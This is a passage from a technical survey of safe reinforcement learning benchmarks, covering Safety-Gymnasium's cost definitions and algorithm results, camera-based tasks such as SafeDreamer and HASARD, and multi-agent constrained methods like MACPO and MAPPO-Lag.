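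| Speed threshold | Velocity | 1 for each step above it |

After the agent presses the correct button in the Button task, all the buttons become invisible for ten steps, and touching one during that time incurs no cost. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page on movable objects, *Free Geom*, also describes a cost based on how far a vase has moved, but this cost is disabled in the Goal task.

The graded rule for hazards would change what the cost limit means. With a hazard radius of 0.2 metres and a weight of 1, a robot would incur a cost of 0.2 per step at the centre and 0.05 per step 5 centimetres inside the edge. A limit of 25 would therefore allow 125 steps at the centre or 500 near the edge, compared with 25 steps anywhere inside the hazard under the old rule.

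The published results probably still use the old rule. On AntGoal1, where only hazards incur costs, all nine average costs that Ji and colleagues report are exact multiples of 0.05. Whole-number costs averaged over 20 episodes would produce this pattern, while graded costs almost certainly would not. The Circle results fit the formula, which adds a cost for every step outside the walls, better than the description, which adds one per crossing. Unconstrained PPO had an average cost of 828.5 on DoggoCircle1, far more than a cost per crossing would plausibly produce.

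### One episode of PointGoal1

The simulator places the Point robot, a goal, eight hazards and a vase at random in a square 3 metres wide at the start of each episode. Safety-Gymnasium's documentation page for this task, *Goal*, lists 48 lidar readings, covering 16 directions each for the goal, the hazards and the vase. The robot's sensors add 12 numbers for acceleration, speed, rotation and magnetic field. The policy maps these 60 numbers to two outputs, a forward or backward force and a turning speed.

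With D as the distance to the goal, each step earns:

r_t = (D_last − D_now)·β

The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* uses β as a plain multiplier, although the documentation calls it a discount factor. The robot also earns a bonus for reaching the goal. A new goal then appears elsewhere while the hazards stay in place. Driving through a hazard adds cost but doesn't stop the robot, and hitting the vase adds no cost at this level. The episode ends after 1,000 steps.

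The distance rewards on the way to a goal add up to β times the total reduction in distance, whatever route the robot takes. If it backs away from a hazard, it loses some reward but earns it back as it approaches the goal, so a detour only takes more time. Suppose the direct route to each goal takes 100 steps, 20 of them inside a hazard, and the detour takes 130. In one episode, a robot that always drives straight reaches ten goals with a total cost of 200, while one that always goes around reaches seven with a cost of zero. With a cost limit of 25, the robot can take the direct route once per episode.

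Level 2 has ten hazards and ten vases in a square 4 metres wide. It has fewer hazards per square metre than level 1 (0.63 compared with 0.89), but PPO's cost with the Point robot rises from 48.2 to 159.3. Most of the added difficulty probably comes from the vases, which add to the cost at level 2 but not at level 1.

### Two hands and a ball

Safety-DexterousHands, another part of the suite, runs on Isaac Gym, a simulator that collects experience by running many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. The task uses two robotic hands. A ball drops near the right hand, which has to catch it and throw it to the left hand, which then brings it to a target position. In the basic version, Hand Over, the bases of the hands are fixed, and the policy receives 398 numbers and controls 40 joints. In a second version, the bases can move and there are 52 controls.

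The reward depends on how far the ball is from its target position and orientation:

r = exp(−0.2(α·d_p + d_r))

Here d_p is the distance to the target, d_r is the difference in rotation, and α sets the balance between them. The reward is 1 when the ball is exactly in place, and it falls towards 0 as the ball moves away.

Cost has nothing to do with the ball. It depends on the joints of the right forefinger... or rather, on whichever forefinger the task constrains, and on how far they bend:

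| Task | Joint | Full range | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Joint | 4 | −20° to 20° | −10° to 10° |
| Safety Finger | 2 | 0° to 90° | 22.5° to 67.5° |
| Safety Finger | 3 | 0° to 90° | 22.5° to 67.5° |
| Safety Finger | 4 | −20° to 20° | −10° to 10° |

In Safety Joint, each step with joint 4 outside its allowed range incurs a cost of 1. In Safety Finger, a step incurs a cost of 1 if any of the three joints is outside its allowed range, however many are. Each allowed range is half the joint's full range. If the joints moved at random and independently over their full ranges, Safety Joint would incur a cost in 50% of steps and Safety Finger in 87.5%, because all three joints would be within their allowed ranges in only one step in eight.

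The project site of Safety-Gymnasium lists the 54 environments in the published comparison, and none of them is a hand task.

### Versions and old scores

Version 1.0 brought the Isaac Gym, camera and multi-agent tasks into the main release. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safety-gymnasium*, version 1.1 revised the camera tasks and added a Formula One racing track. Version 1.2 revised the multi-agent tasks so that the agents interact more, and added FreightFranka, a robot that closes drawers and moves objects in Isaac Gym.

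Neither set of notes lists a change to the single-agent navigation or velocity tasks, so scores on those should be comparable across 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, but scores on the camera and multi-agent tasks may not be. According to the project's instructions, users must download 1.1 and 1.2 by hand because they were too large for PyPI, the usual source of Python packages, but Ji and colleagues published 1.2.1 as a package in August 2023. Two groups that both report results on "Safety-Gymnasium" may therefore have installed different versions and used different camera scenes.

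An earlier change did more to break comparability. Release 0.2.0 moved the velocity tasks from v0 to v1, with new speed thresholds:

| Robot | Threshold in v0 | Threshold in v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.373 | 0.740 |
| Swimmer | 0.048 | 0.228 |
| Walker2d | 1.708 | 2.342 |
| HalfCheetah | 2.880 | 3.210 |
| Ant | 2.575 | 2.622 |
| Humanoid | 2.348 | 1.415 |

A Hopper moving at a steady speed of 0.5 incurs a cost at every step in v0 and none in v1. A Humanoid at a speed of 2 incurs no cost in v0 but incurs one at every step in v1. Only the Ant thresholds are close enough between versions for a rough comparison. The single-agent results below use v1.

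### The first comparison

Ji and colleagues ran their tests with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms that they released with the suite. The 54 environments consist of 40 navigation tasks (five robots, four tasks and two levels), six single-agent velocity tasks and eight multi-agent ones. Their main single-agent table covers the six velocity tasks and level 1 of the navigation tasks.

The Safety-Gymnasium paper compares PPO with eight safe algorithms: PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPO, PCPO, CUP, FOCOPS, CPPO-PID and RCPO. CPPO-PID is PPO with a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier, and RCPO applies the plain Lagrangian update to an algorithm related to TRPO. The cost limit was 25 in all experiments. Each algorithm used the same settings on every task, except for larger networks with the Ant and Doggo agents. The paper reports scores averaged over ten evaluations and several seeds, without standard deviations.

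The counts below cover the 20 navigation tasks in that table. The last column is the average amount by which normalised cost exceeds 1, with tasks inside the limit counted as zero.

| Algorithm | Within the limit | Within it, with at least 25% of PPO's reward | Within it, with at least 50% | Average excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0.23 |
| CUP | 11 | 6 | 3 | 0.80 |
| CPPO-PID | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0.49 |
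| PCPO | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| TRPO-Lag | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0.35 |
| CPO | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.57 |
| RCPO | 7 | 6 | 4 | 0.45 |
| FOCOPS | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.81 |

PPO-Lag met the limit most often, on 14 tasks. TRPO-Lag met it no more often than CPO, which seems to depart from the 2019 ranking, but it exceeded the limit by less on average, and several of its failures were narrow. With a tolerance of 10%, TRPO-Lag would pass on 11 tasks and CPO on 10, while PPO-Lag's count would not change. CUP, by contrast, met the limit on 11 tasks, but its cost was more than five times the limit on CarButton1 and RacecarButton1.

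### Meeting the limit by doing nothing

In seven of its 14 successes, PPO-Lag's reward was less than a quarter of PPO's. On CarButton1, its normalised cost was 0.47 and its normalised reward was 0.01. Before normalisation, its reward was 0.11 per episode, compared with 15.74 for PPO, so the agent had practically stopped pressing buttons. On RacecarPush1, its cost was zero and its reward was negative.

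A robot that never moved would probably meet the limit on nearly all 20 tasks and beat every algorithm in the first column of counts. Requiring some reward removes this advantage. TRPO-Lag ties with PPO-Lag when policies must also earn at least 25% of PPO's reward, and leads when they must earn at least 50%. The two thresholds are arbitrary, but the results show that the best algorithm depends on how much reward a safe policy must earn.

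None of the eight algorithms solved the Button tasks. They stayed within the limit in 13 of the 40 algorithm-robot pairs, and never earned more than about a tenth of PPO's reward when they did. On Circle, they stayed within the limit in only 8 of 40 pairs, but usually earned more than half of PPO's reward in those pairs.

At level 2, inaction is even more common. On DoggoGoal2, all eight algorithms stayed well within the limit but earned less than 1% of PPO's reward. With Ant, Car and Racecar on the same task, no algorithm within the limit earned more than about a tenth of PPO's reward.

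On the Push tasks, normalised reward means little, because PPO itself barely learned them. PPO earned 1.13 per episode with Car and less than 1 with the other four robots, compared with 26.3 on PointGoal1. RCPO's normalised reward of 5.30 on PointPush1, the highest in the table, corresponds to an unnormalised reward of 4.35.

Ji and colleagues conclude that second-order algorithms, which use the KL-divergence matrix H as TRPO does, earn less reward than first-order algorithms on velocity tasks but do better on navigation. Whether they do better on navigation depends on how success is measured. The four second-order algorithms (TRPO-Lag, RCPO, CPO and PCPO) met the cost limit in 32 of 80 navigation cases, compared with 41 of 80 for the four first-order algorithms. If success also requires half of PPO's reward, the second-order algorithms succeeded in 13 cases and the first-order algorithms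 in 8.

### Velocity tasks and the limit

Ji and colleagues write that all the safe algorithms keep their average cost within the limit on velocity tasks. Their own table contradicts this for individual tasks. Four of the 48 results are over the limit:

| Algorithm | Task | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | Humanoid | 2.38 |
| FOCOPS | Swimmer | 1.30 |
| PPO-Lag | Swimmer | 1.11 |
| TRPO-Lag | HalfCheetah | 1.01 |

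The statement is true of each algorithm's average over the six tasks, but only narrowly for TRPO-Lag, at 0.98. TRPO-Lag's low cost on Ant offsets its high cost on Humanoid, where the robot ran too fast for about 60 steps per episode, more than twice the number allowed.

Even so, the algorithms did far better on the velocity tasks than on navigation, where only 73 of 160 results were within the limit. They also differed less from one another. Average reward over the six velocity tasks ranged from 45% of PPO's for PCPO to 61% for CPPO-PID, whereas on RacecarGoal1, a navigation task, normalised reward ranged from −0.04 to 1.19 and normalised cost from 0.24 to 2.58. Ji and colleagues call the differences in reward on the velocity tasks negligible, which is too strong for Swimmer, where reward ranged from 47% to 91% of PPO's.

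Ji and colleagues attribute the contrast to the randomness of navigation layouts, which change every episode. This makes it harder for an algorithm to estimate its own cost accurately. Each update in their experiments used 20,000 steps, or about 20 navigation episodes. If cost varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 50, the average of 20 episodes has a standard error of about 11, almost half the limit. A Lagrangian method then adjusts its multiplier partly in response to chance variation, and CPO bases its prediction on an inaccurate cost estimate. Cost varies less on a velocity task because the running problem is the same in every episode.

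The tasks also differ in what the agent has to learn. A running robot controls its speed directly, and the best safe policy is to run just below the threshold. Since the threshold is about half of PPO's speed, most algorithms earn roughly half of PPO's reward. On navigation tasks, an agent can reduce cost either by learning to steer around hazards or by no longer pursuing the goal, and the algorithms differ in how much they do of each.

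### Oscillation, tuning and stated limitations

During training, PPO-Lag's cost swung further above and below the limit than CPO's. Adding PID control to PPO (CPPO-PID) reduced the time spent far above the limit, and Ji and colleagues conclude that it improves safety. The final navigation policies don't support this conclusion. CPPO-PID met the limit on 9 navigation tasks, compared with 14 for PPO-Lag, and earned at least a quarter of PPO's reward on only two of those 9. On velocity tasks, CPPO-PID met the limit every time, but PPO-Lag did not.

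Ji and colleagues used one set of PID gains, and one starting value and learning rate for the plain Lagrange multiplier. They acknowledge that Lagrangian methods depend heavily on these settings. A high starting multiplier makes early exploration safer but can prevent the agent from learning the task, and a high learning rate causes larger swings. The gap between PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID may therefore be due as much to the chosen gains as to the method.

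They also name two limitations of the suite. It leaves out some kinds of safety constraints, particularly those that arise when people and AI systems work together. All its tasks are simulated, so results may not carry over to complex real-world uses. For future work, they propose transferring policies trained in Safety-Gymnasium to physical robots.

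## Tasks seen through a camera, 2023 to 2026

A physical robot would have to find hazards before it could avoid them. In PointGoal1, the simulator assigns each lidar reading to hazards, vases or the goal, so the agent never has to learn what a hazard looks like. A camera gives only pixel colours, without these labels. A 64 by 64 colour image contains 12,288 numbers, compared with 60 in the usual PointGoal1 observation.

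When a camera replaces the lidar, the reward, the cost and the cost limit stay the same, but the agent has more to learn before it can keep within the limit. It has to tell a hazard from a harmless patch of floor before it can connect the cost to its cause. It also has to judge distance from an object's size and position in the picture, whereas lidar measures it directly. The lidar covers every direction, but a camera with a 90-degree field of view covers only a quarter of the surroundings, so a robot that reverses can enter a hazard that left the picture several steps earlier. Because a single image doesn't show the whole situation, a good policy needs some memory of earlier images. Researchers call this problem a constrained partially observable Markov decision process.

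Training also takes more computation because the simulator has to draw every frame and the network needs extra layers to interpret it. Examples of danger are also scarce. For an agent that just meets the usual cost limit of 25, only one image in 40 comes with a cost, and the share falls as the agent becomes safer.

### Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks

Ji and colleagues designed new scenes for agents with cameras, set on a construction site and on racetracks. The agent receives either a colour image (RGB) or a colour image with the distance to each pixel (RGB-D). As in the navigation tasks, only levels 1 and 2 contain dangers:

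| Task | What the robot does | What it must avoid at level 1 | What level 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuildingButton | operates machines | other robots and obstacles | more of both |
| BuildingGoal | docks at marked positions | hazardous areas | exhaust fans |
| BuildingPush | moves a box to marked positions | restricted areas | fuel drums |
| Race | drives to a goal | grass and roadside objects | a more distant start |
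| FormulaOne | drives to a goal from one of seven checkpoints | barriers and fences | denser barriers near the checkpoints |

The Safety-Gymnasium documentation lists two more vision tasks, FadingEasy and FadingHard, which the 2023 paper does not describe. A Race episode ends after 500 steps, while the documentation gives 1,000 for *FormulaOne*. If every unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, the same cost limit allows twice the share of unsafe steps in a full Race episode as in a full FormulaOne episode.

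Users switch a task from lidar to images by adding "Vision" to its name, as in SafetyAntGoal0Vision-v0. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Vision* page, this works for the ordinary navigation tasks as well, and the construction and racing tasks also have versions without images. Researchers can therefore train one algorithm on both versions of a task and measure how much performance it loses with images.

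Ji and colleagues did not publish a comparison of algorithms on the vision tasks. Their 54 test environments include none of these tasks, and neither does the full list of scores in the appendix. The single-agent networks had two small hidden layers and no image-processing layers. According to an early project description of Safety-Gymnasium, its developers were still validating the vision tasks on a baseline. The counts of how often PPO-Lag, CPO and the others met the limit therefore apply to agents that receive distances directly instead of camera images.

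### SafeDreamer: planning with a learned model

Four of the five researchers behind SafeDreamer also worked on Safety-Gymnasium. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, gave the agent a world model, which is a set of networks that learns from recorded experience to predict the consequences of actions. They extended DreamerV3, an existing world-model algorithm that ignores cost. The model handles each image in three stages:

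1. An encoder compresses the image into a code of 48 variables, each with 48 possible values.
2. A recurrent network combines the code with the latest action and a running summary of earlier steps, and predicts the next code.
3. Other networks reconstruct the image from the code and summary, and predict the reward and the cost.

An agent that sees through a camera needs memory, which the running summary provides. The model can also predict future steps, because stage 2 predicts the next code without the next image. In one demonstration, it received 25 frames and then predicted the next 45 steps from the actions alone.

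One version of SafeDreamer, called OSRP, uses these predictions to plan before every action. It resembles the model predictive control in safe-control-gym, except that the agent learns the model from data instead of receiving equations. The planner works as follows:

1. It generates 500 random sequences of 15 actions.
2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence.
3. The planner scales the predicted cost up to a whole episode and checks it against the limit.
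4. If enough sequences pass, it keeps those with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost.
5. It generates new sequences similar to the ones it kept, for six rounds in all.
6. The robot carries out the first action of a sequence from the final round, and planning starts again.

The check in the third step is:

(C_H / H) · L < b

C_H is the predicted cost over the planning horizon of H = 15 steps, L is the episode length and b is the cost limit, which Huang and colleagues set to 2 on vision tasks. With an episode length of 1,000, one unsafe step in 15 counts as a cost of about 67, so in practice a plan passes only if the model predicts almost no cost. They set the limit above 0 because small errors may lead the model to predict a slight cost even in a completely safe state, and a limit of 0 would then reject every plan.

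The planner cannot account for dangers more than 15 steps ahead. OSRP-Lag, a second version, adds a PID-controlled Lagrange multiplier λ and a network that estimates long-term cost. Among the sequences that pass the check, it selects those with the highest J_R − λJ_C. Planning at decision time is too slow for some uses, so BSRP-Lag instead trains an ordinary policy that chooses actions directly. The policy is trained on 15-step sequences from the world model, with a Lagrangian penalty on the predicted cost.

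### How well SafeDreamer worked

Huang and colleagues tested the three versions of SafeDreamer on PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarGoal1, using image observations. They gave the agent both a front and a rear view to reduce its blind area. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, with five runs per experiment. BSRP-Lag earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method with a Lagrangian penalty, and incurred 94.3% less cost. On PointGoal1 and PointPush1, SafeDreamer matched the reward of unconstrained DreamerV3 at nearly zero cost, so its low cost did not come from standing still.

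The comparison probably favors SafeDreamer somewhat. Huang and colleagues lowered the cost limit from 25 to 2 for LAMBDA and for Safe SLAC, another method that learns from images, but kept most of the original developers' other settings. Some of the gap may therefore come from settings that suited a looser limit.

Huang and colleagues ran no model-free baselines, which learn without a world model, on the five image tasks. They ran those only on the vector versions of PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, again with a limit of 2. PPO-Lag, TRPO-Lag, CPO and Sauté could lower their cost there but struggled to earn reward. This is evidence that a world model helps when data is scarce and the limit is tight, but it is weak evidence of how the model-free algorithms would do with a camera.

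No version of SafeDreamer was best on every task. OSRP earned more reward than BSRP-Lag on PointButton1, where obstacles move and fresh predictions are useful. On PointPush1, BSRP-Lag learned to push the box quickly by wedging the robot's head into a gap in it, a technique the two planning versions had difficulty discovering. Huang and colleagues suspect that the planning versions considered too few plans, and plans that were too short, to find such a precise manoeuvre.

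Further experiments support the idea that the agent must recognise danger before it can avoid it. When Huang and colleagues stopped training the model to reconstruct the image, reward rose more slowly on PointGoal1 and cost did not fall. A larger code led to lower cost on PointGoal2. Giving unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor also seemed to help, which they attribute to such steps being rare.

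They also published results on FormulaOne and on Car-Racing, a two-dimensional game in which the agent sees the car from above and incurs a cost at every step in which a wheel skids:

| Task | Agent | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne, level 1 | DreamerV3 | 32.2 | 56.36 |
| FormulaOne, level 1 | BSRP-Lag | 25.3 | 0.43 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | 775.1 | 580.1 |
| Car-Racing | BSRP-Lag | 763.1 | 0.04 |

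Avoiding skids in Car-Racing reduced the reward by less than 2%, while avoiding barriers and fences reduced it by about a fifth. The small loss from avoiding skids suggests that skidding barely helped the car go faster, so Car-Racing is a weak test of the trade-off between reward and cost.

Huang and colleagues tested driving in MetaDrive, which can supply camera images along with the car's own state and route. BSRP-Lag reached the destination in all ten test drives with an average cost of 2.2, compared with a 72% arrival rate and a cost of 14.1 for PPO with a penalty in the reward. The car waited when traffic ahead was dense and moved on when it thinned. However, the agents trained and drove on the same road, so the cost may be higher on a new one. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) also builds on DreamerV3, using recorded driving and overhead images of the road.

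### HASARD: six tasks in the game Doom

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) objected in *HASARD* that Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks are three-dimensional only in appearance. The robots never move up or down, so every task amounts to reaching a target on a flat map, and the hazards either stay still or follow fixed paths. Their suite, also called HASARD, uses the engine of the shooting game Doom. The engine's physics is crude, but it runs at up to 50,000 steps per second. A training run of 500 million steps takes about two hours on a server with one graphics processor.

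The agent receives a first-person colour image of 160 by 120 pixels, with a 90-degree field of view and a display of its health and equipment at the bottom. An episode lasts up to 2,100 steps, or one minute of play. Unlike the 0-or-1 cost of Safety Gym, most of the costs grow with the amount of harm:

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | delivering weapons to the starting zone | carrying too much weight |
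| Remedy Rush | collecting health items | picking up harmful items |
| Collateral Damage | hitting distant enemies with rockets | killing neutral creatures |
| Volcanic Venture | collecting items from platforms | health lost by standing on lava |
| Precipice Plunge | descending into a cave | health lost in falls |
| Detonator's Dilemma | shooting explosive barrels | killing neutral creatures, and the agent's own injuries |

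Several tasks require more than recognising a dangerous object. In Collateral Damage, rockets take time to arrive, so the agent has to anticipate where the enemies and neutral creatures will be. In Precipice Plunge, it has to judge depth. A fall of up to 96 units incurs no cost, and a longer fall incurs a cost of one tenth of the excess. The steps at level 1 are 24 units high, so walking down them incurs no cost. At level 2, typical rows of pillars differ in height by 192 units, and a fall of that height incurs a cost of 9.6.

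Higher levels also introduce new mechanics. At level 2 of Remedy Rush, the lights go out periodically. The agent can stand still, rely on memory, or look for night-vision goggles, which turn the picture green. From level 1 to level 3, the starting number of health vials falls from 30 to 10 and the number of harmful items rises from 40 to 80. Level 3 of Armament Burden adds acid pits and worthless decoys that weigh the agent down. Tomilin and colleagues designed every task so an agent can avoid all cost. They also provide stricter versions in which, for example, touching lava ends the episode.

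### Results on HASARD

Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO, PPO-Lag, Sauté, P3O, PPOCost and PPOPID, with five seeds each. PPOCost subtracts cost from the reward at a fixed rate, and PPOPID is PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier. The table gives reward and cost for two tasks. The costs of PPO-Lag and PPOPID suggest a cost limit of 5 on both tasks.

| Algorithm | Remedy Rush, level 1 | Remedy Rush, level 3 | Collateral Damage, level 1 | Collateral Damage, level 3 |
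|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.78 / 52.44 | 53.16 / 68.27 | 78.61 / 41.06 | 34.86 / 84.44 |
| PPOCost | 28.21 / 6.75 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 68.71 / 24.04 | 3.93 / 1.35 |
| PPO-Lag | 36.37 / 5.25 | 8.02 / 9.74 | 29.09 / 5.61 | 12.22 / 5.29 |
| Sauté | 20.50 / 9.18 | 1.17 / 3.50 | 26.08 / 7.09 | 2.74 / 2.76 |
| PPOPID | 38.19 / 4.90 | 13.51 / 5.14 | 43.27 / 5.03 | 14.51 / 4.97 |
| P3O | 37.90 / 4.78 | 14.29 / 4.19 | 46.52 / 5.97 | 13.57 / 4.12 |

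Tomilin and colleagues consider PPOPID arguably the most effective method because it consistently meets the limit and usually earns the most reward. Its cost was slightly above 5 in two of these four cases, so their assessment is fair if a small excess doesn't count. P3O was close behind and did better on Remedy Rush at level 3, but it exceeded the limit in several other environments.

PPOCost's fixed penalty again worked poorly, leaving the agent reckless on Collateral Damage at level 1, with a cost of 24.04, and almost inactive on Remedy Rush at level 3. Acting safely while still succeeding also became harder at higher levels. On Remedy Rush, PPOPID earned 75% of PPO's reward at level 1 but only 25% at level 3.

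Armament Burden works differently because it slows down overloaded agents, so one that carries 1.5 times its capacity moves at half speed. At level 3, PPO earned a reward of 1.99 at a cost of 118.2, while PPOPID earned 2.78 at a cost of 33.89. The safer agent therefore earned more, although Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO's rewards as upper bounds. The main results include no human scores, so they don't show how far any algorithm is from skilled play.

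Part of the difficulty at level 3 comes from how the agents explore. PPOPID trained either for 100 million steps on each level in turn or for 300 million steps on level 3 alone. Compared with training on level 3 alone, training through the levels raised the reward from 6.65 to 18.82 on Remedy Rush and from 11.46 to 15.32 on Collateral Damage, with costs near or below the limit. On Remedy Rush, the agent trained through the levels also earned more than the one in the main comparison, which trained on level 3 for 500 million steps. A policy that starts out in a hard environment and becomes cautious early may collect too few useful items to learn how to do so safely.

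Tomilin and colleagues also replaced the textures in Armament Burden at level 2 with one flat colour for each kind of object, which removed much of the work of recognition. PPOPID's reward rose by 21% at a similar cost, which shows that recognition limits a constrained agent. In Precipice Plunge at level 2, they added the distance to each pixel, and PPO's reward rose by 34%. This gain reflects speed of descent more than safety, because PPO ignores fall damage.

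### From vector input to images

Algorithms that did well with vector observations have not reliably done well with image observations. PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier met the limit less often than PPO-Lag in Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, but the order was reversed on HASARD. Sauté had almost no cost in its designers' Car task but exceeded the limit on both level 1 HASARD tasks in the table above. These reversals may have little to do with images, because HASARD also differs in its tasks, code, settings and length of training.

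*CRAX* (2026) tests this more directly by training PPO, PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS on the same tasks with vectors and with images. All four earned less reward from images, and the three constrained methods did not reliably stay within the limit even after giving up reward. In five of the eight environments, no method, including PPO, learned a useful policy from images, so the difficulty there was learning the task at all.

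## Tasks with several agents, 2021 to 2026

A camera hides part of the scene from an agent. When several agents act at once, each of them also has to act without knowing what the others are about to do. Researchers describe such tasks as constrained Markov games, which extend the CMDP from one agent to n. At every step, each agent i chooses an action from its own policy π_i. The environment then returns one reward, which all agents share, and a separate cost for each agent. With c_i as agent i's cost limit, the problem is:

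maximise J_R(π_1, …, π_n) subject to J_C,i(π_1, …, π_n) ≤ c_i for every agent i

An agent that stays far below its limit can't pass the unused part to another agent.

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) used this definition in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* for what they describe as the first benchmark suites for safe learning with several agents. In their version, an agent's cost at each step depends on the state and its own action, and other agents affect its later costs by changing the state. For example, two cars that could each cross an unprotected junction safely alone may enter it at the same moment, unaware of each other. A car that runs a red light may endanger nobody at first but disrupt traffic and cause an accident later. An agent can therefore exceed its cost limit because another agent's policy changed, even if its own did not.

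### MACPO and MAPPO-Lag

Gu and colleagues proposed two algorithms, MACPO, which extends CPO to several agents, and MAPPO-Lag, which does the same for PPO-Lag. Both update the agents one after another in random order. For agent i, MACPO solves:

maximise E[A_R(s, a_earlier, a_i)]

subject to J_C,i(π_k) + E[A_C,i(s, a_i)] ≤ c_i and KL(π_i, π_k,i) ≤ δ

Here π_k is the team's old joint policy, and a_earlier is the actions of the agents that have already updated, drawn from their new policies. Agent i therefore seeks the best response to its teammates' latest behaviour. The individual reward advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action, so improving the agents in turn also improves the team. MACPO also keeps CPO's recovery step.

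The paper offers a proof that an idealised version of this procedure never lowers the reward and keeps every agent within its limits, provided the team starts within them. The proof uses the bound:

J_C,i(new) ≤ J_C,i(old) + E[A_C,i] + ν_i · Σ_h KL_max(π_h, π_k,h)

with ν_i = 4γ·max|A_C,i| / (1 − γ)². The last term allows for the effect of all the agents' changes on agent i. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν_i is 39,600. If agent i is 5 below its limit and its own update adds no predicted cost, the whole team may then move by a total KL divergence of only about 0.00013.

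The practical algorithm drops this term and gives each agent a fixed trust region. Its size was 0.01 in Safety-Gymnasium's tests, about 80 times the whole team's allowance in the example. Two agents can then both use the same margin. For example, they might jointly control a robot with a cost of 23 and a limit of 25. If each agent's update would add 2, each passes the check on its own, but together they bring the cost to 27. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) lists sampling error, local approximations and finite line searches as further reasons why MACPO's guarantee does not hold on every run of the trained policy.

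MAPPO-Lag gives each agent its own multiplier. In the paper's pseudocode, this multiplier restarts from zero for every batch of experience, unlike PPO-Lag's, and then adjusts over a few gradient steps. The experiments use five steps, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge may be too few to enforce the constraint exactly early in training. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that MAPPO-Lag takes less computing time than MACPO on most of the challenging tasks but does not guarantee that hard constraints are met.

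### Several agents in one body

In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls part of a single robot. In 2x4 Ant, for example, two agents each control four of the robot's eight joints, and in 4x2 Ant, four agents each control two. The Ant incurs a cost of 1 at every step when its torso is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or it has toppled over. HalfCheetah shares a corridor with moving obstacles and incurs a cost whenever one is less than 9 metres away. A companion suite, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, divides the joints of robot arms among agents that lift and stack objects or fit a peg into a hole.

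The locomotion costs depend on the position of the torso, so all agents in a body incur the same cost, and giving each agent its own cost limit makes no difference. The agents also can't collide with each other as two robots can. One policy could control the whole body, as in the single-agent tasks, so these tasks mainly test whether agents can coordinate when each controls only some of the joints. Such coordination matters for modular robots, which Gu and colleagues give as an application.

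The experiments compared two safe algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lag, with three unconstrained ones over five random seeds. Both safe algorithms brought cost down to about zero, even from unsafe starting policies, while the unconstrained algorithms violated the constraints heavily. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lag generally earned more reward. Neither earned more than HAPPO, an unconstrained algorithm that also updates agents in sequence.

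### MAPPO-Lag and MACPO in Safety-Gymnasium

Ji and colleagues also divided single robots among several agents, but for their velocity tasks. The table gives normalised reward and cost at a cost limit of 25. The reward baseline is MAPPO, an unconstrained version of PPO for several agents.

| Task | MAPPO-Lag reward | MAPPO-Lag cost | MACPO reward | MACPO cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x4 Ant | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
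| 4x2 Ant | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.28 |
| 6x1 HalfCheetah | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 3x1 Hopper | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| 9\|8 Humanoid | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.30 |
| 2x3 Walker2d | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.21 |

MAPPO-Lag stays within the limit on all seven tasks, while MACPO exceeds it on four, though only narrowly on Hopper. MAPPO-Lag also has the higher average reward, 0.47 against 0.41. MACPO earns more reward only on the two HalfCheetah tasks, where it stays within the limit with six agents but exceeds it with two.

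Ji and colleagues leave the suite's eighth task of this kind, 2x1 Swimmer, out of this comparison but include it in their appendix. On that task, MAPPO-Lag had a cost of 59.73, more than twice the limit. MACPO met the limit with a cost of 20.83, but its reward was −4.02, so it had not learned to swim forward. Across all eight tasks, MAPPO-Lag therefore met the limit on seven and MACPO on four, including this one.

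On six of the eight tasks, MAPPO-Lag exceeded the speed threshold in less than one step per episode, although 25 were allowed. That is safe but probably too cautious. The Humanoid results are weak evidence for either algorithm because even unconstrained MAPPO earned only 975 there, while HAPPO earned 2,718 and a single PPO agent controlling the whole body earned 9,118.

### Separate robots in one space

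When each agent is a separate robot, the robots can block or hit each other, as several learning vehicles can in traffic. One robot may also be safe while another is in danger. In Safety-Gymnasium's later MultiGoal tasks, for example, several robots navigate to goals among hazards in a shared space.

The SafePO library averages cost over the agents. If one robot has a cost of 50 and its partner has none, the average meets the usual limit of 25, although the first robot's cost is twice that. A limit on the average is therefore weaker than the separate limits in a constrained Markov game. When the agents share a body, the two are equivalent because every agent has the same cost.

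Du, Gou and Cai (2025), in *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System*, set a separate collision limit for each agent. They built Safe MPE, a version of a simple two-dimensional simulator, in which each agent has to reach its own goal while avoiding obstacles and other agents. The limit is one collision per agent in a 100-step episode.

The SS-MARL algorithm uses a graph neural network. Each agent, obstacle and goal is a node in a graph, with links from an agent to its goal and to whatever lies within its range. Agents pass messages along the links and learn how much weight to give each message. After two rounds of messages, an agent also has information about things beyond its range. The size of the network doesn't depend on the number of agents, so a policy trained with three agents can run with many more.

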